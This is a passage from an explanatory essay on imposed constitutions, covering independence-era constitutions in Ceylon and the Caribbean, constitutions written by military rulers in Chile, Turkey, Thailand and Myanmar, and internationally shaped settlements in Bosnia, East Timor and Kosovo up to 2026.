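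Ceylon's break had a more troubling effect. Section 29 of the old constitution barred laws that discriminated against a religious or ethnic community, and in 1964 the judges of the Privy Council in London indicated that Ceylon's parliament could not remove it. The protection was weak, and had not stopped parliament from making Sinhala the only official language in 1956. The new constitution dropped it, gave Buddhism the "foremost place" and wrote the status of Sinhala into the constitution. The main Tamil party had already left the assembly. Many Tamils therefore had a better case than before that others had imposed a constitution on them, although this one was written entirely in Ceylon.

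Countries also did not always break the legal chain with Britain at the same time as they stopped using British institutions. Canada ended appeals to the Privy Council in 1949, while its constitution was still a British statute. Trinidad and Tobago adopted a republican constitution in 1976 but kept the Privy Council as its final court. In November 2026 that court ruled that Trinidad's anti-buggery laws do not criminalise private, consensual sex between adults of the same sex, as Jamaica Gleaner's *BUGGERY LAW SHOWDOWN* (2026) reports.

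A similar challenge in Jamaica faces a "savings clause", which shields some older laws from constitutional review, including parts of an 1864 colonial statute. Jamaica's parliament included this protection in the Charter of Rights it adopted in 2011 to replace the 1962 bill of rights. A London court may therefore decide whether to strike down a colonial law that Jamaican legislators chose to protect.

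### How long independence constitutions lasted

Wheare's prediction was largely right about Africa. Tanganyika replaced its constitution after one year, Malawi after two, and Ghana and Nigeria after three. Uganda's government overthrew its constitution after less than four. Botswana and Mauritius still use amended versions of theirs.

He was wrong about the Caribbean, where only two of the twelve independent former British colonies, Guyana and Trinidad and Tobago, have replaced their independence constitutions. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimate that democratic constitutions last 42 years on average. By 2026, Jamaica's had lasted 64 years and Barbados's 60.

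Strict amendment rules may be part of the explanation, since governments found change easier where they needed no referendum. Trinidad's ruling party could create a republic in 1976 because it held two-thirds of the seats. But where a referendum needed a two-thirds majority, that threshold has rarely decided the result. In St Vincent in 2009, after six years of consultation, 55 per cent of voters rejected a draft that would have removed the monarch, so it would have failed under a simple majority too. Majorities in Grenada (2016 and 2018) and Antigua (2018) also voted against proposed reforms. The rule did stop Nevis from leaving its federation with St Kitts in 1998, when 61.7 per cent voted for secession. It may also have discouraged governments from attempting reform.

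These votes are weak evidence that people are attached to the old constitutions, because voters who reject a government's reform may just dislike the government. A commission in Trinidad had warned in 1974 that voters in constitutional referendums would mostly follow their party. St Vincent's draft was also 160 pages long.

### The Caribbean in 2026

Barbados became a republic on 30 November 2021 without a referendum. According to Barbados Parliament's *The Constitution of Parliament*, entrenched clauses can be amended by only two-thirds of each house, and the governing party had won all thirty elected seats in 2018. The last governor-general became the first president. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *Golding warns against misuse of Speaker’s powers* (2026), Barbados has since amended its constitution again to bring in a Speaker from outside parliament, and Jamaica's opposition leader, Mark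 Golding, wants his country to study that model.

Jamaica's attempt has stalled. The government's December 2024 bill to remove the monarch lapsed when parliament dissolved for the 2025 election, and Campbell (2026), in *Legislative agenda under pressure as Parliament resumes*, reported in September that the process had not restarted. The opposition wants Jamaica to leave the Privy Council for the Caribbean Court of Justice at the same time, but the government prefers a Jamaican final court. The justice minister, Delroy Chuck, asked the opposition in June to return to the talks, and Jamaica Information Service's *Justice Minister Urges MPs to Revisit Bill to Make Jamaica a Republic* (2026) quotes him as insisting on consensus. The rules the two parties wrote in 1962 to protect each other now let either one obstruct the change.

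Bahamian Prime Minister Philip Davis said in October 2026 that he was open to the country becoming a republic but had no plans for the referendum this would require, according to Walker's *Bahamas* (2026).

### Imposed with consent?

Albert's idea of a constitution imposed with consent fits Canada before 1982. It also fits the Caribbean countries that still use the Privy Council, because a court in London decides their constitutional cases and, on his account, does so by invitation.

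These constitutions were arguably imposed, because people who must accept a constitution to become independent are not free to refuse it. Robinson describes the making of these constitutions as "asymmetrical" cooperation and argues that they locked in British oversight after independence.

This reply is strongest where Britain insisted on a particular term and made it hard to remove, as with Zimbabwe's land clause or Grenada's two-thirds rule. It is much weaker for Jamaica, whose parties wrote the clauses they cared about most. It also weakens with time. Guyana ended appeals to the Privy Council in 1970 without British reprisal, and in 2018 voters in Grenada and Antigua chose to keep the court. Those votes look like the invitation Albert has in mind. Jamaica's position is less clear, because in 2005 the Privy Council itself struck down the laws that would have replaced it, ruling that parliament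 had not followed the required procedure. *Panton urges new KCs to help end Jamaica's reliance on Privy Council* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) recounts the dispute.

### The five questions

1. **Who drafted the text?** Local politicians usually settled the main terms with British ministers, and lawyers in London finished the text. India's Constituent Assembly wrote its own.
2. **What could nobody on the receiving side negotiate?** This varied a great deal. Zimbabwe had to accept temporary protection for white seats and land, while Jamaica's parties got most of what they wanted.
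3. **Who could refuse, and at what cost?** Party leaders could, at the risk of delaying independence or losing power to a rival. Voters in British colonies rarely had the chance.
4. **Who ratified it?** In most British cases the British government did, by Order in Council, often after a vote in the local legislature. The Irish approved their 1937 constitution in a plebiscite.
5. **How easily could the people change it later?** Most governments in Africa did so within a few years. Several Caribbean countries need a referendum, and Canada needed the British Parliament until 1982.

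## Why have some constitutions written by military rulers outlived them?

Generals who write a constitution for their own country stay there and often keep the army's loyalty after giving up office, whereas colonial governments lost most of their influence over a constitution once they left. Such generals produced the constitutions of Chile (1980), Turkey (1982), Myanmar (2008) and Thailand (2017), which are cases of what Roznai calls internal imposition.

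New democracies often inherit their constitutions from the old regime. In *How flawed constitutions undermine democracy*, the political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo count 122 transitions to democracy since 1800 and find that this happened in 80 of them. Their book *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* lists the devices that outgoing rulers write into constitutions, including favourable electoral systems, appointed legislators, legal immunity and supermajority rules. Ginsburg (2014), in *¿Fruto de la parra envenenada?*, places Chile's constitution in a small group of constitutions that promise a return to elections after a set period, try to fix certain policies permanently, and contain a way of enforcing both.

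### How Chile's generals protected their rules

Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973. According to Wikipedia's *Ortúzar Commission*, a commission under Enrique Ortúzar, a former justice minister, began work on a new constitution less than two weeks later and met until October 1978. An advisory council then revised the draft, and the junta settled the final text.

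Chileans voted on the junta's constitution on 11 September 1980. According to a chronology by the news agency IPS, 67.04 per cent voted in favour and 30.19 per cent against. The junta had closed Congress, outlawed political parties and destroyed the electoral rolls, so nobody could check who had voted or whether anyone had voted more than once.

The constitution kept General Augusto Pinochet in power until a plebiscite in 1988 on whether he should have eight more years. He lost, with 55.9 per cent voting no, and in 1990 Patricio Aylwin became president at the head of a centre-left coalition. Pinochet remained commander of the army until 1998, and the president had no power to dismiss him.

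Aylwin's coalition had won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats, and the right-wing parties had won 16. The constitution added nine appointed senators, whom Pinochet and bodies sympathetic to him had picked. If all nine voted with the right, it had 25 votes to the government's 22.

The electoral system made it hard to win a larger majority. Each district had two seats, and a coalition took both only if it won more than twice as many votes as its nearest rival. If one coalition won 60 per cent and the next won 35, each got one seat. Laws on subjects such as education and elections needed the votes of four-sevenths of the members of each house, and constitutional amendments needed three-fifths or two-thirds. The right could therefore protect the constitution with little more than a third of the vote.

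Scholars disagree about whether the 1980 constitution helped Chile become a democracy. Robert Barros, a political scientist, argues that it bound the junta. In 1985 the Constitutional Tribunal, which the generals had created, ruled that an independent electoral court had to supervise the 1988 plebiscite. In *Chile's 'Procedurally Regulated' Constitution‑Making*, Couso (2021) thinks democracy came in spite of the constitution. He points out that Chile was returning to an old democratic tradition, and that it had unelected senators for the first fifteen years of restored democracy. Both can be right, because the constitution probably helped to secure an honest count in 1988 and then limited what elected governments could do.

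### Reform by instalments

After Pinochet's defeat, the regime and the opposition negotiated a first set of amendments, which voters approved in July 1989. These lifted the ban on Marxist parties and raised the number of elected senators from 26 to 38. The opposition got a less restrictive constitution but, in practice, agreed to govern under it.

Chile's right-wing parties blocked the largest changes to the constitution until 2005, when Congress abolished the appointed senators, let the president dismiss military commanders and reduced the National Security Council to an advisory body. By then the right had less to lose, because the unelected seats no longer guaranteed it extra votes. Former presidents could become senators for life, and centre-left governments had a say in the appointments. President Ricardo Lagos replaced Pinochet's signature on the constitution with his own. Congress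 changed the two-seat electoral system in 2015.

Each change made replacing the whole text less urgent. But the reforms removed the generals' privileges much more thoroughly than their policies, and critics blamed the constitution for protecting private provision of pensions, health care and education. *Chile* (2021), an article in the Spanish journal *Revista de Estudios Políticos*, describes three stages in which opponents first rejected the constitution outright, then tried to reform it while in government until 2005, and afterwards sought to replace it.

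In October 2019 a rise in metro fares in Santiago set off mass protests, and Chile's political parties agreed to ask voters whether they wanted a new constitution. A year later 78 per cent said yes.

### Two rejected drafts

Left-wing parties and independents dominated the elected convention that wrote the first draft of a new constitution for Chile. The right held less than a third of the seats, too few to block anything. In September 2022 voters rejected the draft by 62 per cent to 38. A right-wing majority controlled the second drafting body, and its largest party had opposed replacing the constitution. Voters rejected that draft too, in December 2023, by 55.8 per cent to 44.2.

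Very different people may have rejected the two drafts, so these votes weren't necessarily a late endorsement of Pinochet's constitution, as amended. If the same people voted both times, as few as 18 per cent of them could have rejected both drafts, because 62 per cent rejected the first and 55.8 per cent the second, which adds up to about 118. The true share was probably higher, but the totals don't show by how much.

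The two votes also offered different choices. Before the first, President Gabriel Boric had said that a rejection would lead to a new drafting process, so people could vote no and still expect a new constitution. By the second, he had ruled out a third attempt during his term, so voters knew that a rejection would leave the old text in place. This makes the 2023 result somewhat better evidence that voters accepted the old constitution, although many of those who voted no were on the left and had wanted to replace it for decades, but thought the new draft was worse.

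The 2020 vote is ambiguous too, because voting was voluntary and only about half the electorate took part. The 78 per cent therefore amounted to about four in ten registered voters. The later votes were compulsory and included millions of people who had not voted in 2020. The three results show that most voters preferred the amended constitution to two particular drafts. They do not show that most would have preferred it to a draft the main parties had agreed on, because voters were never offered one.

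### Turkey

Turkey's generals took power on 12 September 1980. According to Country Studies' *The Constitution*, they set up a 160-member assembly to draft a constitution, appointing 40 members directly and choosing the other 120 from a list of about 10,000 names that provincial governors had helped to compile. The assembly adopted its draft on 24 September 1982, and the generals then reviewed it. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly expressed concern at the time that they could still change the text before the referendum on 7 November (PACE 1982). The preamble, reproduced by Refworld, states that the generals' council gave the constitution its "final form".

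In the referendum, 91.4 per cent voted yes on a turnout of 91.3 per cent. The generals had banned campaigning against the constitution, and people who did not vote lost the right to vote for five years. The same ballot made the coup leader, General Kenan Evren, president for seven years, so voters could not approve the constitution without also electing him.

Turkey's 1982 constitution gave the military commanders permanent seats on the National Security Council, alongside the president and senior ministers, and required the cabinet to give priority to the council's decisions. It also protected the coup's leaders from prosecution. However, the new parliament had no appointed members, so elected politicians could remove these protections if enough of them agreed. In 2001, when Turkey wanted to join the European Union, parliament gave the council a civilian majority and made its decisions advisory.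 A 2010 referendum repealed the immunity clause. The National's *Turkey votes for sweeping reforms* (2010) quotes Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, describing the loser as "the spirit of coup d'états". A court sentenced Kenan Evren, who had led the coup, to life imprisonment in 2014, and he died the next year while his appeal was pending.

Amending a constitution gradually does not always make it more liberal. In 2017, during a state of emergency, Turkish voters narrowly approved amendments that abolished the office of prime minister and gave its powers to President Erdoğan.

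Most Turkish parties have said they want to replace the 1982 constitution, but they disagree about what should come next. A commission with members from all four parties in parliament agreed on only about sixty articles before it broke up in 2013. Erdoğan returned to the idea in May 2025 and asked a team of lawyers to start a draft. The opposition suspects that he mainly wants another term. His alliance won 323 of the 600 seats in 2023, and calling a referendum on an amendment requires at least 360 votes.

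### Thailand

Thailand's army seized power in May 2014, and its government appointed the committee that wrote the constitution. About 61 per cent of voters approved it in August 2016, after the junta had made it a crime to campaign on the question and arrested dozens of people. The new king then requested changes, so the constitution that took effect in April 2017 differed from the one people had voted on.

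For its first five years, Thailand's 2017 constitution let the junta choose all 250 senators, who joined the 500 elected members of the lower house in choosing the prime minister. A candidate needed 376 of the 750 votes, so the army's candidate needed only 126 elected members if every senator backed him. A candidate whom every senator opposed needed 376 of the 500 elected members. The coup leader, Prayut Chan-o-cha, kept his office this way in 2019. In 2023 the senators blocked Pita Limjaroenrat, whose party had won the most seats.

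The junta's senators left in 2024. Candidates for the Senate chose the 200 new ones from among themselves, with no public vote, according to The Straits Times' *More than 20 Thai senators accused of election fraud*. The new senators no longer help choose the prime minister, but a constitutional amendment still needs the support of a third of them. In October 2025 an amendment bill from the Pheu Thai party failed because too few senators voted for it, The Nation's *Bhumjaithai and People’s Party amendment clears first reading* (2025) reports. Two months later a committee proposed dropping the requirement for future amendments, but members of Bhumjaithai, the conservative party of Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul, helped restore it, according to The Star's *House in chaos as Bhumjaithai breaks with People’s Party over Thai Senate* (2025).

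The Constitutional Court has added further stages. Voters must agree that they want a new constitution, then approve the drafting procedure, and finally approve the draft. In the first vote, on 8 February 2026, 58.64 per cent of all ballots were yes and 30.46 per cent were no, according to official figures in VTV's *Thailand announces results of constitutional amendment referendum* (2026). About 21.6 million people voted yes, nearly five million more than had approved the existing constitution in 2016.

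Verfassungsblog's *New Constitution, Anyone?* (2026) objected before the vote that Thais had to decide without a draft, a model or a clear procedure. The result is therefore good evidence of dissatisfaction with the 2017 constitution, but weaker evidence of support for any particular replacement. Chile's first vote in 2020 also produced a large majority for a text that nobody had yet written.

Progress since then has been slow. In May the government promised an amendment to allow a drafting assembly. In June, as the Thai news site Prachatai (2026) reported, Bhumjaithai withdrew its support from Pheu Thai's version, fearing that it broke the court's ban on letting the public elect the drafters directly. By 3 July the opposition leader, Nattapong Ruangpanyawut, was suggesting that parliament amend individual sections, starting with the twenty-year national strategy, while the full rewrite waited,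 according to the news agency InfoQuest (2026). In September the Election Commission accused 26 sitting senators of rigging their own selection.

### Myanmar

Delegates selected by Myanmar's army spent more than a decade, with a long interruption, working on the principles of the 2008 constitution. The junta held the referendum on 10 May 2008, eight days after Cyclone Nargis, which killed some 138,000 people, according to The Irrawaddy's *Referendum on Military-Drafted Constitution Pursued Amid Cyclone Devastation* (2019). The junta postponed the vote for two weeks in the 47 worst-hit townships, but announced a 92 per cent yes vote elsewhere before those townships had voted, according to DVB's *Junta claims 92 percent endorse constitution* (2008). The final figures were a 92.48 per cent yes vote on a turnout of 98.1 per cent.

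Myanmar's 2008 constitution reserves a quarter of the seats in parliament for serving officers, and amendments to its main provisions need more than three-quarters of the votes. The army fills 166 of the 664 seats. The 498 elected members make up exactly three-quarters, so even if they all agree, they are one vote short of passing such an amendment.

A further clause bars anyone with a foreign spouse or children from the presidency. It kept the opposition leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, from becoming president, but she entered parliament in 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Burma Reject Constitutional Referendum* (2008) had expected the clause to keep her out of all elected office. After her party won the 2015 election, it passed an ordinary law creating the post of state counsellor for her, from which she led the government.

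Aung San Suu Kyi's party tried to reduce the army's share of seats in Myanmar's parliament in 2020, but the officers holding those seats voted the proposal down. In February 2021, after she had won another election, the army arrested her and took power, citing the constitution's emergency provisions. Her allies declared the constitution void, and civil war followed. The generals held elections in three rounds from 28 December 2025 to 25 January 2026, after dissolving her party. They controlled too little of the country to hold a vote everywhere. The army's party won most of the seats. Myanmar's constitution has not outlived its authors, who still rule under it.

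### An author who stays

When occupiers leave, the constitution they leave behind needs local defenders. A constitution written by a country's own military rulers has them from the start, because officers, friendly parties and judges all benefit from its rules. Citizens under occupation may rely on the occupying troops to restrain their rulers, but under a domestic junta the army itself rules, and anyone who resists a breach of the constitution must face the army that wrote it.

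Albertus and Menaldo (2014) argue that a constitution held over from a dictatorship makes the former dictator less likely to be punished. Many political scientists doubt that a constitution can protect a dictator who has given up power, because nobody can force the next government to keep it. Pinochet and Evren both fit Albertus and Menaldo's argument for a long time. Chilean prosecutors made no progress against Pinochet until after his arrest in London in 1998, and Evren was in his nineties when his immunity ended.

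The four cases differ most in who had to consent to change. In Turkey, elected politicians had to consent from the start, and in Chile the right-wing parties had the deciding votes. These politicians could bargain, and they gave up the generals' clauses once these became less useful to them. In Myanmar, the officers themselves had to consent, and they would have been voting away their own power. Thailand falls in between, because its senators are formally civilians but owe their seats to a procedure the junta designed.

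Unlike these four, some military constitutions did not last. Brazil replaced its military constitution in 1988, three years after the generals left power, and Thailand's army abolished an earlier army-backed constitution in 2014.

### The five questions

| | Chile (1980) | Turkey (1982) | Myanmar (2008) | Thailand (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted the text? | Conservative lawyers, then the junta | An assembly the generals chose, then the generals | Bodies the army selected | A committee the junta appointed, with later changes for the king |
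| What could nobody negotiate? | Pinochet's term in office and the appointed senators | Evren's presidency and the commanders' role in government | The army's seats and its veto | The appointed senate |
| Who could refuse, and at what cost? | Voters, but the junta would have stayed in power | Voters, but the generals would have stayed in power | Voters, but the junta would have stayed and open opponents risked prison | Voters, but the junta would have written another draft and campaigners risked prison |
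| Who ratified it? | Voters, with no electoral rolls | Voters, with no opposing campaign | Voters, days after a cyclone | Voters, with campaigning restricted |
| How easily could the people change it later? | Only with the right's consent, so the main changes took until 2005 | Parliament could with a large majority, and has done so often | Only with officers' votes | Only with a third of the senators, and a full rewrite needs three referendums |

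## What followed when international mediators and administrators shaped constitutions in Bosnia, East Timor and Kosovo?

In Bosnia and Herzegovina, foreign mediators produced a constitution to end a war, and since 1997 a foreign official has been able to overrule the politicians elected under it. The United Nations had even more power in East Timor and Kosovo, which it began to govern directly in 1999, before either had its own constitution. In all three places the outsiders acted through the UN or a group of states, which is often thought to make imposition more acceptable than when one occupier acts alone.

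### Bosnia's constitution

Bosnia declared independence from Yugoslavia in 1992, and a war among its Bosniacs (mostly Muslim), Serbs and Croats killed about 100,000 people. In November 1995 American mediators brought the region's leaders to an air force base near Dayton, Ohio, for three weeks of talks. The presidents of Bosnia and Croatia attended, and Serbian president Slobodan Milošević negotiated for the Bosnian Serbs, whose own leaders faced war crimes charges.

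Bosnia's constitution is Annex 4 of the peace agreement, which the leaders signed in Paris on 14 December 1995. American lawyers wrote most of it, in English. Its preamble states that the three peoples, "Others" and the country's citizens "hereby determine" the constitution, but the citizens never voted on it. The Bosnian president, Alija Izetbegović, said that the peace might not be just but was more just than continued war. He could have refused the terms only by risking more war.

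*Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, a 2025 judgment by the European Court of Human Rights, reproduces the main articles of Bosnia's constitution. They divide the country into two "entities" with wide powers of their own, the mainly Bosniac and Croat Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina and the mainly Serb Republika Srpska. The head of state is a three-member Presidency. Voters in the Federation elect its Bosniac and Croat members, though each person may vote for only one of them, and voters in Republika Srpska elect the Serb member.

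Bosnia's parliament has two chambers, and both must approve every law. The House of Peoples has five Bosniacs, five Croats and five Serbs, whom the entities' legislatures choose. If three of the five delegates from one people declare that a bill would destroy a vital interest of that people, it needs a majority in each of the three groups. A separate veto protects the entities. In the 42-seat House of Representatives, for example, ten of the fourteen members from Republika Srpska can stop any law.

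These rules reassured each side that the others could not outvote it, and Bosnia has not gone back to war. But they bar Jews and Roma from the Presidency, as well as Serbs who live in the Federation and Bosniacs who live in Republika Srpska. On the 2013 census figures, about one resident in nine cannot stand for the Presidency where they live.

### Why the vetoes protect themselves

An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in the House of Representatives and must also pass the House of Peoples, where the vetoes apply. Most of the politicians who would have to approve a change owe their seats to the existing rules. A candidate for a reserved seat can concentrate on one community but would face much wider competition if the seat were open to everyone.

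The parties also want incompatible reforms. Serb parties want to protect Republika Srpska's powers. The largest Croat party objects that Bosniacs, who greatly outnumber Croats in the Federation, can decide who fills the Croat seat in the presidency. It objects mainly to Željko Komšić, who won the seat four times with many Bosniac votes. Parties supported mostly by Bosniacs are more willing to give up ethnic seats, but Bosniacs are half the population and would gain most from ordinary majority voting.

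Bosnia's parties came closest to agreeing on constitutional reform in April 2006. A package of amendments would have replaced the three-member Presidency with a single president and strengthened the central government. It won 26 votes in the House of Representatives, two short of the 28 it needed. Its main opponents were a Bosniac party that thought it left the entities too strong and a breakaway Croat party. The Serb parties did not block it. The only amendment to pass since 1995 was adopted in 2009 and concerned the status of Brčko, a small self-governing district.

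### The High Representative

The Dayton agreement also created a High Representative, an international official who oversees its civilian side. *Bosnia Reclaiming Local Power from International Authority* notes that Annex 10, which set up the office, gave it only modest tasks, such as to "monitor" and "facilitate". Local politicians then obstructed the settlement for two years. In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, a group of states and organisations that supports the agreement, met in Bonn and accepted that the High Representative could impose laws and dismiss officials.

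The High Representative soon imposed a citizenship law and a national flag that parliament had failed to agree on. In June 2004 Paddy Ashdown, a British politician who then held the office, dismissed about sixty Bosnian Serb officials in one day, mainly because the authorities had failed to arrest war crimes suspects. The officials could not appeal to any court with power over his decision.

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, reviewed the High Representative's powers in its March 2005 *Opinion on the Constitutional Situation in Bosnia and Herzegovina*. It accepted that Bosnia had needed these powers after the war but found them incompatible with democracy and harder to justify the longer they lasted. It also warned that they could make local politicians dependent on the High Representative.

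In *Speech by the High Representative and European Union Special Representative, Paddy Ashdown*, Ashdown told Bosnia's parliament that he substantially agreed with the Commission, but that "constitutional change is your matter, not mine". A statement by his office (OHR, 2005) quotes his view that Bosnia could begin its journey to Europe with its "ramshackle structures" but could not finish it with them. Ashdown had the power to dismiss elected politicians, but he left constitutional change to the politicians who benefited from the rules that produced the deadlock.

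One of his successors, the German politician Christian Schmidt, changed the Federation's own constitution on election night in October 2022 to enlarge its upper house. In April 2023 he suspended that constitution for a day so that a new government could take office.

The High Representative may also have discouraged compromise, as the American guarantees did in Cuba. A party leader who makes an unpopular concession loses votes, but one who holds out can let a foreigner impose the same law and then denounce him for it. Tanja Topić, an analyst quoted in European Western Balkans' *What's the future of OHR in Bosnia and Herzegovina after Schmidt leaves?* (2026), thinks instead that the political elites have confirmed that they need a guardian, because reforms go backwards when the decisions are left to them. Both explanations predict deadlock whenever the High Representative holds back, so deadlock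 isn't evidence for one over the other.

### Two cases in Strasbourg

Bosnia's constitution gives the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans discrimination, priority over all other law, but contradicts it by reserving offices for three ethnic groups.

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, went to the European Court of Human Rights because they were barred from standing for Bosnia's Presidency and House of Peoples. In December 2009 the court ruled in *Sejdić and Finci* that this was discrimination without an objective and reasonable justification. It accepted that the arrangements had been designed to end a brutal war, but by then the country had been at peace for fourteen years. Later rulings extended the principle to a woman who declined to declare any ethnicity and to a Bosniac living in Republika Srpska.

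Bosnia has not changed its constitution to comply. In March 2025 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises the court's judgments, warned that time was running out before the 2026 elections. Voters again elected one Bosniac, one Croat and one Serb to the Presidency on 4 October 2026.

Slaven Kovačević, an adviser to Komšić, instead complained as a voter that the combination of ethnic and territorial rules prevented him from voting for the candidates he preferred. In August 2023 a seven-judge panel of the court agreed with him by six votes to one. If that ruling had stood, Bosnia might have had to abandon the link between territory and ethnicity as well as open its offices to minorities.

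The government of Bosnia and Herzegovina asked for a rehearing before the court's seventeen-judge Grand Chamber, which declared Kovačević's case inadmissible on 25 June 2025. The judges held that a voter must show direct personal harm. The European Court of Human Rights' *Publication of the complete text of the judgment concerning Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025) explains that Kovačević was trying to change the country's constitutional structure in general, not to defend his individual rights.

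The judges also found that he had abused the right to apply to the court by making unsupported accusations against its president and giving misleading information about his ethnicity. A city council website had listed him as a Croat until June 2024, when the entry was removed at his request. Six days later he sent the court a printout that showed the field blank.

A critique in Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that the Grand Chamber created uncertainty by reopening a case that the court had already decided on its merits. A reply on the same blog, *Not a Curtain Drop, but an Abuse of Rights*, stresses that the judges found an abuse of rights by 16 votes to 1, and that this ground mattered as much as the others. The case concerned the right to vote, whereas *Sejdić and Finci* (2009) concerned the right to stand for election (Strasbourg Observers, 2025). The 2009 judgment therefore still binds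 Bosnia, but voters now find it much harder to challenge the system as a whole.

### Dodik and the crisis over the office

Milorad Dodik, then president of Republika Srpska, refused to recognise Schmidt's authority. In 2023 he signed laws intended to stop the entity from applying decisions by the High Representative and Bosnia's Constitutional Court. Schmidt had already annulled those laws and made it a crime to disobey his decisions. On 26 February 2025 a state court sentenced Dodik to a year in prison and banned him from political office for six years, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

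Republika Srpska's assembly responded with laws that barred the state's police, prosecutors and courts from working on its territory. For some months Bosnia faced its most serious constitutional crisis since the war. Dodik lost his appeal that summer, the election commission ended his mandate, and in October the assembly repealed the laws. The state's own institutions had enforced the judgment, which is a better sign for the constitution than another decree would have been, although Dodik's offence was disobeying a foreign official.

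Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026. He cited "huge and unexpected" pressure from Washington, according to BSS's *US diplomat named acting Bosnia top envoy* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP. The United States wanted to keep the post but have the next High Representative hand power to Bosnian institutions, while Russia called for the post to be closed immediately. In June the council's steering board twice failed to agree on a successor. Washington favoured an Italian diplomat, while Britain and Germany favoured a French one. Louis Crishock, the American deputy, became acting High Representative on 1 July. The board missed its 14 July target for a permanent appointment.

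Some Bosnian parties want to close the Office of the High Representative, some would move it to Brussels and others support it (Katić, *Ukidanje, selidba ili podrška?*). Carl Bildt, the first High Representative, said that after thirty years the office was no longer useful and that Bosnia needed a new initiative (24sata, *Schmidt završio mandat visokog predstavnika*). High Representative Christian Schmidt's staff had earlier said that the office's work remained essential because Bosnia had not carried out key reforms (quoted in Karadza 2026, *OHR potvrdio da Christian Schmidt napušta poziciju visokog predstavnika u BiH*).

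Crishock was still acting High Representative after the October elections, according to N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*. Republika Srpska's assembly had by then demanded that foreign judges leave the Constitutional Court, where the constitution reserves three of the nine seats for judges chosen by the president of the European Court of Human Rights. Crishock told the assembly's leaders to propose an amendment, which other groups could block with the same vetoes that protect Republika Srpska's powers.

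### East Timor: an elected assembly in a hurry

Indonesia invaded East Timor, a former Portuguese colony, in 1975. In a referendum organised by the UN in August 1999, 78.5 per cent of voters chose independence. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then destroyed much of the territory. In October the Security Council created a transitional administration under Sérgio Vieira de Mello, a Brazilian UN official, and gave him all legislative and executive authority.

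The international administration decided how East Timor would make its constitution. A regulation of March 2001 provided for an elected assembly of 88 members, which had 90 days to adopt the text with at least 60 votes. The assembly could become the first parliament if the constitution provided for it.

Before the election, about 38,000 people attended more than 200 meetings that UN-appointed commissions held around East Timor. Fretilin, the party that had led the resistance to Indonesia, won 55 of the 88 seats in August 2001. With a small ally, it could reach the 60 votes it needed without its main opponents. The assembly made little use of the commissions' reports and worked largely from an existing Fretilin draft that borrowed heavily from Portugal's constitution.

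The assembly took about six months in the end, but the public had only about a week to comment on the full draft. Timorese and foreign organisations complained that this was far too short for a largely rural population, many of whom could not read. Most also could not follow Portuguese, the language of the draft. In March 2002 the assembly adopted the constitution by 72 votes to 14 and turned itself into the parliament. Its members had therefore written the rules for a body in which they would sit, and Fretilin avoided an election until 2007. The country became independent on 20 May 2002.

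The UN had set the procedure for writing the constitution but not its content. Timorese politicians chose to divide power between a president and a prime minister, against the advice of some foreigners who preferred a simpler system. Haste probably hurt the opposition parties and the public more than Fretilin.

East Timor's constitution came close to failing in 2006. The government dismissed nearly 600 soldiers who had complained of discrimination, and fighting among soldiers, police and gangs killed dozens of people and drove about 150,000 from their homes. The prime minister, Mari Alkatiri, resigned, and the government asked Australia and other countries to send troops. In 2008 rebel soldiers shot and seriously wounded the president, José Ramos-Horta.

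Fretilin won the most seats in East Timor's 2007 election but went into opposition, disputing the president's decision to ask a rival coalition to govern. The UN mission left at the end of 2012. Presidents and parliamentary majorities have since quarrelled over budgets and ministers, and in 2018 the president called an early election to end one deadlock. Governments have continued to change through elections. No foreign official has had the power to settle these disputes since 2002, though foreign troops helped to contain one of them.

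### Kosovo: a constitution bound by a plan

Kosovo, a province of Serbia with a large Albanian majority, came under UN administration in June 1999, after NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. The Security Council resolution that set up the administration promised substantial self-government but left open whether Kosovo would become independent.

In May 2001 the head of the UN mission in Kosovo issued a *Constitutional Framework for Provisional Self-Government*. Local and foreign experts had worked on it together, but the Albanian members did not get the referendum on Kosovo's future that they wanted. The framework created a 120-member assembly, with twenty seats reserved for minorities, ten of them for Serbs. The head of the mission kept control of foreign relations, among other matters, and could dissolve the assembly.

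Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, led UN talks on the final status of Kosovo. When Serbia and the Kosovo Albanians could not agree, he sent the Security Council a plan in March 2007 that proposed independence under international supervision. The plan set out what a constitution would have to contain, including the twenty reserved seats, minority vetoes, strong local government for Serb areas and temporary places for foreign judges on the Constitutional Court. It also barred Kosovo from uniting with any other state, including Albania. Russia, an ally of Serbia, would not accept the plan, and the Council never endorsed it.

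Kosovo declared independence anyway on 17 February 2008 and promised to carry out Ahtisaari's plan in full. The Serb deputies stayed away from the vote. A Kosovar commission wrote the constitution with foreign advisers. Pieter Feith, the Dutch diplomat appointed to supervise Kosovo, certified that it matched the plan's terms before the assembly adopted it in April. One article gave the plan precedence over the constitution wherever they conflicted. Kosovo's leaders accepted this because the United States and most EU members had made it a condition of their support for independence.

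Feith could annul laws and dismiss officials, much like the High Representative in Bosnia, but his powers had an agreed end. In September 2012 the states overseeing him decided that Kosovo had done enough to carry out the plan, and the assembly removed references to it from the constitution but kept the minority protections.

An amendment still needs the votes of two-thirds of all members and two-thirds of the twenty who hold minority seats. Seven minority members can therefore block any amendment, and Serbs hold ten of the seats. Laws on some subjects that matter to minorities, such as languages and municipal boundaries, need a majority of the minority members as well as of the whole assembly. Kosovo's constitution lists these subjects, which leaves less room for obstruction than in Bosnia, where a group can declare almost any bill a threat to its vital interests.

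The limits have not prevented conflict. When Serb deputies would not support an amendment to create an army, the assembly used ordinary laws in December 2018 to expand an existing security force into something close to one. The constitution gave Serbs valuable protections, but many never agreed to belong to the state, and Serbs in the north have often refused to accept Kosovo's institutions at all. In an unofficial referendum there in February 2012, more than 99 per cent of voters rejected them.

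### Is imposition by many states more legitimate?

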